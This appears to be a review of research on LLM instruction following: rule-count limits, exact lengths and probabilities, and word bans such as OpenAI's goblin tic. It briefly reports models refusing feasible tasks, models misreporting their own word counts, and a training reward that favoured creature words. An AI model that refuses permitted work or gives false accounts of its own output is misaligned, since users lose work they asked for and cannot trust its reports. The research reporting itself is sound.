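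Results from newer models also suggest that the rate at which a model follows each rule falls as rules are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules concerned the essay's form, such as its number of paragraphs and exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all the rules in 93.8% of essays with ten rules. If its rate per rule had stayed constant, it would have kept them all in about 77% of essays with 40 rules, but it did so in 23.8%, and in none with 80. The real effect may be larger, because the rules about form were harder and made up half of the list at ten rules but only an eighth at 40.

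Vasileva's rules are harder, and the 15 models together passed only about 71% of tests with a single rule. With eight rules, they passed 40.7% of the individual checks and kept all eight in 5.7% of answers. Within each model, failures on different rules were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.07, which supports the claim of independence. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%, because 40.7% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard sets of rules. The strong models presumably produced most of the complete successes.

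This independence has exceptions. A wrong sentence count breaks every rule that depends on the number of sentences. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible prompts were refusals, and a refusal can break most of the rules at once.

IFScale extends the range to hundreds of rules. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models for a business report that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. As the list grew, the success rate per keyword fell for every model, in one of three patterns. The two best models stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then declined. Others declined steadily, and the weakest lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

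Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 500 keywords, including 68.9% of them. At 100 keywords it included 98.4%, but if the misses were independent, only about 20% of its reports would have contained all 100. OpenAI's o3 included 97.8% of the keywords at 250, and under the same assumption it would have produced a complete report about once in 260 attempts.

### Why the thresholds differ so much

Vasileva concludes that models reliably follow no more than five to six rules at once. Kutomanov measured a capacity of 37 to 38 rules for GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than the best ones Vasileva tested, but the two figures measure different things.

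| Study | Kind of rule | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | Mixed, such as sentence counts, alphabetical order and required words | All rules kept in at least half of answers | Up to 6 rules for the best model, 2 or fewer for 12 of the 15 |
| Eliav | Five rules of form, the rest required or banned words | All rules kept in at least half of answers | 20 rules for three models, 10 for two, none at 40 |
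| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Required keywords | Share of keywords included | 98% of 100 and 69% of 500 for the best model |
| Kutomanov | Word substitutions | 95% of substitutions correct | 37 to 38 rules for GPT-4o mini |

Part of the gap exists because Vasileva and Kutomanov define success differently. Vasileva sets the limit at the point where a model fails more often than it succeeds, and few developers would call a model reliable at that point. The figure of five to six also fits only the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kutomanov counts individual substitutions. A model that applied 37 rules once each with 95% accuracy would get the whole text right only 15% of the time.

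The difficulty of the rules matters more. Vasileva defines a model's limit as the number of rules it can follow all together in half of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit on IFScale would be between 50 and 100 keywords by that standard, assuming that missing one keyword doesn't affect the chance of missing another. That is roughly ten times the limit for GPT-5.5, a newer model, on mixed rules.

Kutomanov argues that most tests confuse the number of rules with the difficulty of satisfying them all in one text. He cites a rule limiting lines of code to 79 characters. When five other code-style rules were added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of following it fell from 97% to 2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 20%. These figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the models' limits and how much to the harder task.

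In Kutomanov's own test, the model receives a meaningless stream of common nouns and a list of substitutions such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the text with those substitutions. Applying one rule never changes what another requires, and a program can check every word. Kutomanov used 2,958 requests to estimate how accuracy depends on the number of rules, the length of the text and the proportion of words to replace. When every word needed replacing, the number of rules the model could follow at 95% accuracy fell to 18 or 19.

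IFScale also tested GPT-4o mini, which included 94% of the keywords when there were ten and 65.6% when there were 50. So the same model drops below 95% at ten rules or at nearly forty, depending on the task. Vasileva remarks that a limit of five to six is close to estimates of human working memory, but doesn't claim a common mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the limit varies so much with the type of rule.

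Results also depend on the output limit. When Vasileva raised Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second, because it had been using up its tokens on reasoning. A higher limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three rules to five. Asking models to plan before writing had no consistent effect on the threshold.

### Which rules fail first

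As rules are added, models' compliance with rules about the structure and order of a text falls about twice as fast as with rules about individual words, relative to how well they follow each rule alone. In Vasileva's results, models nearly always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so 40% of the time on average across all the numbers of rules tested. The average for the right number of sentences was 54%. Compliance fell much less for required words, from 98% alone to an average of 80%, and for a banned word, from 98% to 90%. Yun and colleagues found the same pattern at about 75 rules, where GPT-4.1 followed 67% of the rules about structure and 89% of those about content.

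Vasileva attributes this to models having to keep track of a rule throughout the answer. Compliance tended to fall fastest on rules where models earned a lot of partial credit without fully passing, and she infers that added rules use up a limited capacity for tracking. There could also be a simpler explanation, since a rule that applies to every sentence can fail in many places, and other rules about the same sentences leave fewer texts that satisfy them all.

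When two rules can't both be followed, models tend to break the same one each time. Vasileva's test required models to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone". They included the word in 73% of cases but never avoided the letter. A developer who accidentally writes conflicting rules may therefore find that one of them is never followed.

Adding an instruction can also make a model worse at the task itself. Kutomanov cites a case where a rule about the answer's format cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A compliance test should therefore also measure the quality of the answers.

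### Position and format

Developers often put their most important rules first, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. On IFScale, models missed more keywords from the last third of the list than from the first, especially when there were 150 to 200 keywords. The difference shrank above 300 keywords, when models were failing throughout the list. Yun and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow later rules. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed earlier rules more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later ones more often. Vasileva tested at most 12 rules in random order and found that position had almost no effect.

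Eliav also compared rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini Flash. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Formatting the list with headings and bullets instead of plain text changed compliance by only a point or two for most models, and not always in the same direction. But Gemini Flash did far worse when the rules were written as continuous prose or as a table. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18 points lower with prose than with the plain-text list, and many of its answers contained fragments of what looked like internal rule-checking in place of the essay. A developer who changes a prompt's layout or the model behind it should rerun the compliance test.

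Grouping related rules seems to be a safer change. It raised the share of rules followed for all seven models that Yun and colleagues tested, by 1 to 5.5 points, but still no model followed every rule in any text.

### How well models keep single, clear rules

Most of these experiments overload the model on purpose, but many real systems need only a few simple rules, and compliance with such rules is often very high. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, each of the seven models answered in JSON, a standard data format, at least 97% of the time when told to, even though the prompts contained about ten rules on average. Over 99% of answers passed a rule limiting sentences to 25 words, but a pass required only half marks, so some of those answers may have contained longer sentences. In Vasileva's test, the 15 models together scored at least 98% on several individual rules, such as using a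 bullet list or writing no digits.

Models can still break a rule that looks just as simple. Purpura and colleagues also told models to format their text as lists using only dashes. Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 42%. Weaker models also lower the average. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) ran 20 short prompts on 256 models available through one online service, and the models passed 66.9% of the constraint-compliance tests.

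A model that follows a particular rule 99% of the time is good enough for a lot of work. If one product description in a hundred has the wrong format and a program can detect it, the developer can request another. Some prompts will keep failing, but only occasionally.

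## Asking for exact lengths, counts and probabilities

Language models have trouble following some instructions even when given only one. When asked to write a summary of exactly 300 words, or to answer "1" 45% of the time, a model can usually repeat the target and explain what would meet it, but its output often misses by a wide margin.

### Why models lose count

Language models read text as tokens, which don't show how words are spelled. The word "strawberry" may reach the network as two or three tokens, each only an entry number in the vocabulary, so the model has to have learned the spelling from text. Writing a word out one letter at a time gives each letter its own token, which the model can then count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) cites work in which splitting text into characters and reasoning step by step raised letter-counting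 accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98%.

Word boundaries are easier to detect, but counting words still requires a running total, and the network has no component that keeps one. Xie and Lee showed 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how many "tokens" each contained. Average accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words and below 20% for sentences of ten. The wording of the question probably makes the models look worse at counting words than they are, because a model could reasonably take "tokens" to mean its own tokens instead of words.

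Writing to an exact length also takes planning. A model ends an answer by producing a special end token, which has to become likely right after the last permitted word and not before. The text has to reach its conclusion at the same point. A model with only a rough sense of length will rarely hit the target exactly, especially in long answers. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers are normally distributed around the target, with a standard deviation of 5% of the target. About 8% of its 100-word answers will have exactly 100 words, but only about 0.8% of its 1,000-word answers will have exactly 1,000.

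### How far off the lengths are

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. It scored each answer out of 100 by how close its length was to the target. An answer 10% too short or 25% too long gets about 61. When the instruction asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, and at 8,192 words models refused or stopped early in more than 10% of cases on average.

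Scores were much higher when the instruction was "at most", and 19 models scored above 90. Meeting an upper limit is weaker evidence of control, but a developer who can accept a range should still ask for one.

Models also misreported the lengths of their own answers. Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count to the end of its text. The models they give as examples wrote too much for short targets and underreported the length of what they wrote, while for long targets they wrote too little and overreported it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when its text was far from that length, so a word count in a model's answer is not evidence that the model counted the words.

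Reasoning models can count in their reasoning trace before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, drafted a reply there, counted the words and revised the draft if the total was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with longer ones. A later paper, *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), also describes existing models as struggling to track how much they have written.

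### Writing the count into the text

Since a model conditions on everything it has already written, it can keep a count by writing the count down. Xie and Lee's prompt makes the model put a number before every word, counting down from the target. A three-word answer looks like "(3) Cats (2) sleep (1) often (0)", and software then removes the numbers. At each step the model only has to subtract one from the last number, which is an easy pattern to continue. They number every word because numbering every fifth word would leave the model to count the four in between.

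The test asked for passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic. The share with exactly the right length changed as follows:

| Model | Plain instruction | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, started far ahead and improved the least. Its average error rose from 4% to 48% of the target, because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers.

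The countdown can make the writing worse. On questions that needed a useful answer, GPT-4.1's exact hits rose from 9.7% to 74.9% with the countdown, but its quality score from a judge model fell from 4.84 to 4.06. The paper's abstract gives a hit rate above 95%, which its results table contradicts. When the model wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown, it got 66.9% exact hits and a quality score of 5.33, both higher than with the plain instruction.

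*Plan-and-Write* (2025) uses a similar idea, prompting the model to count words as it writes and then tidy the result. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, software does the counting instead, pausing the model after each sentence to measure the text so far and insert the total into the context.

### Asking for a "1" 45% of the time

Unlike a length or a count, a requested probability can't be checked from a single answer. A tester has to ask the same question many times in separate calls and compare the frequency of each answer with the requested one.

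In principle, a model is well suited to giving answers with requested probabilities, since the decoder already picks tokens at random. To answer "1" 45% of the time and "0" otherwise at a temperature of 1, the logit for "1" must be 0.2 below the logit for "0". The instruction has to produce that gap, but instructions don't usually shift logits by precise amounts.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 independent calls for each value of p. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45%, it answered "1" in 2% of calls. It almost always answered "0" when p was below 50% and "1" when p was above 50%. Seven other models showed the same pattern. Raising Gemini's temperature from 1 to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

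Changing the temperature doesn't solve this problem. If requests for 30% and 45% both produce the same large gap between the scores of the possible answers, they result in the same probabilities at any temperature. A reasoning model may also have settled on an answer in its trace before it generates the final token.

The probability stated in the prompt strongly affected the output. With each word set at 50%, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, the strongest word preference in the test. With "sun" set at 49%, Gemini never chose it, so the model was responding to which word had the larger probability and ignoring the size of the difference.

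### The gene-mapping task

The coin flips are artificial, so Yang and Zhang also posed a problem from genetics. A sequencing machine produces a short fragment, called a read, that matches two genes equally well. So far, 1,000 other reads have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. The model must assign this read to one gene. The final totals should reflect the true activity of both genes, so the model should choose A 40% of the time.

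All five models worked this out in their reasoning, but then chose A close to 0% of the time. With 500 such reads, the correct strategy would assign about 200 to A and 300 to B, which keeps the ratio at 2 to 3. Assigning them all to B changes the ratio to 1 to 2, so gene B looks twice as active as gene A instead of one and a half times as active.

Choosing gene B went against the prompt, which asked for accurate totals, and against the models' own conclusion that they should choose at random. The choice is partly defensible, because gene B gives the best chance of being right about any one read, and a model that sees only one call has no totals to balance.

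Yang and Zhang suspect that post-training causes this, because it rewards models for giving the single best answer. They didn't test the idea, but Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for it in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked for a random digit with reasoning switched off and looked at the first token's probabilities. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base version, before post-training, gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

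### Several answers in one reply

Models come closer to a requested probability on average when they can see their earlier answers, but those answers aren't independent. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, each with a 49% chance of being "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The average was about right, but two independent draws would have matched each other about half the time. When they asked for ten answers per reply, each with a 15% chance of being "1", the replies clustered heavily around exactly one "1". Ten independent draws would give exactly one "1" only 35% of the time.

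This is enough for some uses, such as making a list with a sensible mix of items. But the draws aren't independent, and anyone who learns the pattern can predict the next answer. Gu and colleagues found sequences that repeated every ten numbers. Models asked for 1,024 values in one reply also struggled to produce that many, another example of the counting problem.

### Newer models and reasoning models

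Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran a broader test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. They drew 1,000 samples from each model for each distribution and tested statistically whether the samples matched it. When each sample came from an independent call, ten of the models failed on every distribution and the other passed on one. When a single reply contained all 1,000 samples, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six.

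The errors were substantial, which the pass rates alone don't show, because a test with 1,000 samples fails a model even for fairly small errors. When asked for a "1" 70% of the time, six of the 11 models missed by 31 or 32 percentage points, about as much as if they had always answered "1". Zhao and colleagues also asked for exam questions with the correct answer placed at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of the questions and at A in 4.5%.

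This problem seems to persist in newer models. Gu and colleagues told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request. With truly random inspection, an attacker who knows the pattern succeeds 75% of the time. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

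Reasoning helps a little in some cases. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) asked five models to answer "heads" 30% of the time. GPT-4o got exactly the score of a model that always answers "tails". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as a model that answers "heads" 4% of the time. On a fair coin, two of the reasoning models came close to a real random-number generator. But *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of the reasoning from nothing to 500 words and found that more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the error.

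### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues adapted a standard statistical method, rejection sampling, to work through a prompt. Software flips a fair coin to get a 0 or a 1 and gives the model the result, a description of the coin and the probability wanted. The model replies only whether to accept the result. If it rejects, the software flips again. The model should accept a proposed value x with probability

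A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

P(x) is the probability wanted for x, Q(x) is the coin's probability of producing it, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the coin is fair and the target is a "1" 30% of the time, M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Out of 100 flips, it would then keep about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so about 30% of the kept flips would be ones.

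It is surprising that rejection sampling works, because it relies on choices that models get wrong, such as accepting something 43% of the time. Across 101 target probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of about 20 percentage points when asked directly and 6 with rejection sampling. Three other models also improved, in most cases reducing their error by more than half.

Part of the explanation is that the coin is itself random. A model that rounded every probability to 0 or 1 would miss by 25 points on average if asked directly. If it rounded the acceptance probability in the same way, it would miss by only about 14, because it would always accept one of the two values and the coin would supply some variety.

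Xiao and colleagues checked this by removing the coin and always proposing a "1", with the wording adjusted so that correct acceptance would match the target. The average miss was then about 12 points, so some of the gain came from the prompt, but only through a mistake the model often made, which was to leave M out of its calculation. When they told it to include M, the miss without the coin went back up to 18 points, compared with 7 with the coin. The random flips seem to be the more dependable part of the method. It takes up to two calls per answer on average if the model accepts proposals as it should.

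### Generating a random string first

String Seed of Thought prompts the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string, so it needs no external source of randomness. To choose "heads" 30% of the time, the model might write "k7Qz" and convert each character to its standard numeric code (107, 55, 81 and 122). It then adds the codes to get 365 and takes the remainder after dividing by 10. A remainder of 0, 1 or 2 means heads and anything else means tails. Here the remainder is 5, so the model chooses tails.

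The string doesn't have to be very random, because adding up many characters evens out the bias in each. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for the case where the characters are independent and the number of remainders, M, is prime. The remainder's distance from a perfectly even spread is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

where each d is the distance of one character's remainder from an even spread, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. With 11 remainders and ten characters that each have a distance of 0.25, the bound is about 0.0015. Characters in a model's string do depend on each other, and a second proof covers that case with a different calculation.

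On the 30% task, the method cut the mismatch between requested and observed frequencies by 85% to 98% in all five models. DeepSeek-R1's mismatch fell from 0.0696 to 0.0015, about the same as the 0.0019 for a real random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors against programs built to exploit patterns, the method led to roughly even results, whereas ordinary instructions to play randomly led to losses.

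The method requires a model that can do the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba found that models below about 8 billion parameters often can't. It can also fail if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character. The randomness still has to come from the decoder, so the method normally fails under greedy decoding.

### Calling a random-number tool

The obvious solution is to let the model run code. Yang and Zhang report that this works but don't show the data. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote sensible code that called Python's random-number function, but the results were the same every time. Each call started a fresh copy of Python, apparently with the same seed, the starting value that determines the numbers. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always write the necessary line. Calls made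 at almost the same moment could still be biased.

Putting a random number in the prompt avoids the problem. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can multiply 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, round down to 4 and pick the fifth colour, since the count starts at zero. Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more did this well enough to pass the statistical tests for both an even spread and a bell curve. When the models had to make up the number themselves, the biases returned.

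### Control by the model or by the procedure

With the countdown and the random string, the model itself writes the count or string and then uses it, much as people count on paper when they can't keep a total in their heads. The only other steps are ordinary decoding and some cleanup. The model hits the target far more often this way, which is a real gain in target control by the success-rate standard, even though the gain disappears if the prompt doesn't describe the procedure.

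Rejection sampling is a mixed case because much of the improvement comes from the software's random draws and its loop. With an inserted word count, the model and the counter control the length together. With a random-number tool, the program sets the frequencies, and the model has to call the tool correctly and use the result.

When a developer knows the probabilities in advance, the safest design is to pick the option at random in software and tell the model in the prompt which one to write about. The model then only has to follow an ordinary instruction. The gene-mapping task can be split in the same way: the models were good at working out the 40%, so they could return that number and a program could assign the reads.

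## Forbidding words and habits

Avoiding a word can be harder than it looks, even though the model only has to leave something out, not hit an exact length or probability. The instruction "do not mention Paris" puts "Paris" into the context, and language models tend to reuse words from their context. The model therefore has to lower the word's score wherever it would fit, even after a question whose natural answer is "Paris". "Write about Lyon" avoids this problem because "Lyon" belongs in the answer.

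People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Several researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models, both in the network's internal activity and in the probability of the forbidden word.

### What raises and lowers a forbidden word's score

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the parts of a network that make a forbidden word more or less likely. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has over 1,000 attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They disabled the heads one at a time and found that 27% had been raising the forbidden word's score and 30% lowering it, while the rest made little difference. Most of these effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest heads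 changed the score by up to 4 logits, enough to multiply or divide a word's odds by about 55. The strongest suppressing heads tended to be in layers 8 to 13 of the network's 32, and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17.

Rana studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and located the conflict in a different place, the last six of the model's 28 layers. The feed-forward networks there, which process each position in the text separately, raised the forbidden word's score whether or not the ban succeeded. On the prompts that called for the word most strongly, the feed-forward network in the final layer raised the score by 12.4 logits when the ban failed and 9.7 when it worked. Attention lowered the score, but only by about one logit. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different methods as well as different models. Rana measured what each component added directly to the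 word's final score, whereas disabling a head in a middle layer also changes what all the later layers compute.

Giving more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" can't be what makes a model break a ban. Rana found this pattern in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

### Whether a ban backfires

Mann and colleagues also measured the forbidden word's probability, using 5,000 prompts and nine open models of up to about 20 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and a ban, such as "do not mention Eiffel", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word's probability was highest soon after the ban. The effect was strongest when the text in between was about the same topic and weakest when that text was repetitive. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

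Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound, but their baseline makes it hard to interpret. They compared the banned word's probability shortly after the ban with its probability after the ban and the longest intervening texts. A word mentioned a moment ago may well be more likely than one mentioned a thousand tokens earlier, whether the prompt banned it or recommended it. In every model with a clear rebound, the effect had halved within the shortest quarter of the intervening texts, as it would if the effect of mentioning a word faded with distance. The experiment included prompts with no ban, but the published rebound figures don't use them as the baseline, so the figures don't show that banning a word makes it more likely than saying nothing about it.

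Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did include that comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, though mainly for the model's internal activity. They took 17 concepts and 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, and prepared five versions of each task. One version didn't mention the concept (such as "white bear"), one asked the model to include it, one banned it by name, one banned it by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and one banned something unrelated. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the network's activity whether a concept is present.

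In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes detected a banned concept much more strongly than one the prompt hadn't mentioned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest average gap was 0.63 when the probe read activity averaged over the text and 0.28 when it read only the last token. The probes detected a concept even more strongly when the model had been asked to include it. The same order (included, banned, absent) appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the ban only described the concept. In the strong form of human rebound, a suppressed idea would be more active than one a person is free to think about. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently support such an effect in the models.

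The banned concept also slightly affected the text. A model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. On average, a ban raised the text's similarity in meaning to the forbidden concept by only 0.012 compared with prompts that didn't mention it. The paper also reports that no answers under a ban contained the forbidden words, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention the concept. However, the analysis of banned concepts excluded answers that broke the ban, so the zero isn't a reliable compliance rate.

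Rana measured the same word's probability with and without the ban, which gives a more direct answer. The ban raised that probability on about 16% of the 2,500 prompts. This happened in 27% of the failures, a substantial minority, and in 13% of the successes.

Banning a word helped more when the model was already likely to use it. On prompts where the word had at least an 80% chance of appearing without the ban, Rana's averages imply that the ban cut its probability by about 56 percentage points. Where the word had less than a 20% chance, the ban made almost no difference on average. It slightly lowered the word's probability on 942 of those prompts, but on the other 62 it raised the probability by an average of 41 points and the model used the word. Developers may therefore gain little from banning a long list of words that the model rarely uses, at least with a model like this one.

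### The goblin habit

These experiments each forbid a word that fits a particular prompt, but developers often want to stop a habit that may appear in any conversation. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the text needs to communicate.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures.

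The investigation pointed to a setting that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it mentioned the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but the training reward for this personality also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

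OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to the habit carrying over from samples with the prompt, helped by a loop in which the model's own answers became training examples for later models. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

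The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, despite never having a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added a ban to the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the ban appeared twice in the published prompt. The ban listed the six creatures and extended to all other animals and creatures, except where one was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

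### Whether the goblin ban worked

OpenAI hasn't said how often Codex mentioned goblins with and without the ban, and there seems to be no good independent measurement. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous models, saw more creature words from GPT-5.5 with no ban in its own prompt. This confirms the habit but doesn't show whether the ban reduced it.

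*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of five GPT models with and without the whole Codex prompt. The questions asked for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", and topics to discuss in a conversation about fantasy. Each question was run ten times per model in each condition. GPT-5.5 didn't mention goblins in either condition, so the ban had nothing to reduce. GPT-5.2 used the word "goblin" in 13 of 30 runs without the prompt and one of 30 with it, while GPT-5.4 used it in three of 30 both ways. The drop for GPT-5.2 can't be attributed to the ban alone, because the Codex prompt contains over 3,500 words of other instructions.

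Those other instructions, or the ban itself, also had the side effect of reversing GPT-5.5's answer to whether goblins were good or bad. It answered "bad" in all ten trials without the Codex prompt and "good" in all ten with it.

The habit persisted outside Codex. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists eight goblin phrases from one ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." But OpenAI describes adding the ban only to Codex, so these phrases don't show that the ban failed either.

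A proper test would be easy to run because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines. Anyone could give both versions the same few hundred coding tasks and count how often each one mentions creatures.

### The em dash

The Codex prompt also forbids em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI-generated text, unless the user asks for them. There are some measurements for this case.

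ChatGPT had a reputation for using em dashes even when users told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users put the ban in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that the same request in an ordinary message might not work. In a post quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding em dashes. Neither statement included a compliance rate.

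*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested the effect of a ban by asking models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. The first version of the prompt had no restrictions, the second banned headings, bullet points and other formatting, and the third added "Do not use em dashes" to the second. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
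|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Formatting banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Formatting and em dashes banned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

The full set of instructions removed two-thirds of GPT-4.1's dashes, but a user would hardly notice the improvement in compliance. If the remaining dashes were scattered at random, only about 2% of its 1,000-word essays would contain none, compared with about 21% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 did worse in 5,000-word essays, where it used 6.97 dashes per 1,000 words despite the ban. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, though individual writers ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

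Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both used no em dashes when told not to, but Claude's result is better evidence of control because it used many when free to do so, while GPT-5.4 rarely used them anyway. Both samples were small, and if each had ten essays, as in Freeburg's main experiment, up to about 26% of essays could still break the rule. The count also covered only the em dash character, so a model could score zero by switching to double hyphens. Freeburg ruled out such substitutes for Meta's Llama models, which used no em dashes at all.

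These results don't test Altman's claim directly, because Freeburg put the ban in the request itself and used the models outside ChatGPT. They do suggest that OpenAI's models changed. Without any restrictions, GPT-4.1 used about 15 times as many em dashes as GPT-5.4.

### Rewording, retraining or blocking

An instruction can say what to write instead of forbidding a word or habit. For example, "Call a software fault a bug" keeps the word "goblin" out of the context. Rana recommends trying this, and Mann and colleagues suggest it for further research, but neither tested it. Rana expects it to help only where naming the word raised its probability. Removing all those failures would have cut the failure rate under greedy decoding from 25% of prompts to 18%.

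Banning a concept by describing it instead of naming it may not help. When Ramnauth and Scassellati did this, the concept remained easy to detect in the network's activity, and the text moved towards it by 0.012, the same amount as with a named ban. Instructions to include a concept can fail too. When they gave the model such an instruction, only 48.3% of its answers contained one of the concept's listed names.

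Freeburg found that a general ban on formatting was nearly enough to stop Claude Opus 4.6 from using em dashes, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 used far fewer once the prompt mentioned them explicitly. Because models differ, it makes sense to compare a plain ban, a positively worded instruction and no instruction on the same inputs, and to keep whichever works best. If an unwanted word rarely appears without an instruction, it may be best not to mention it.

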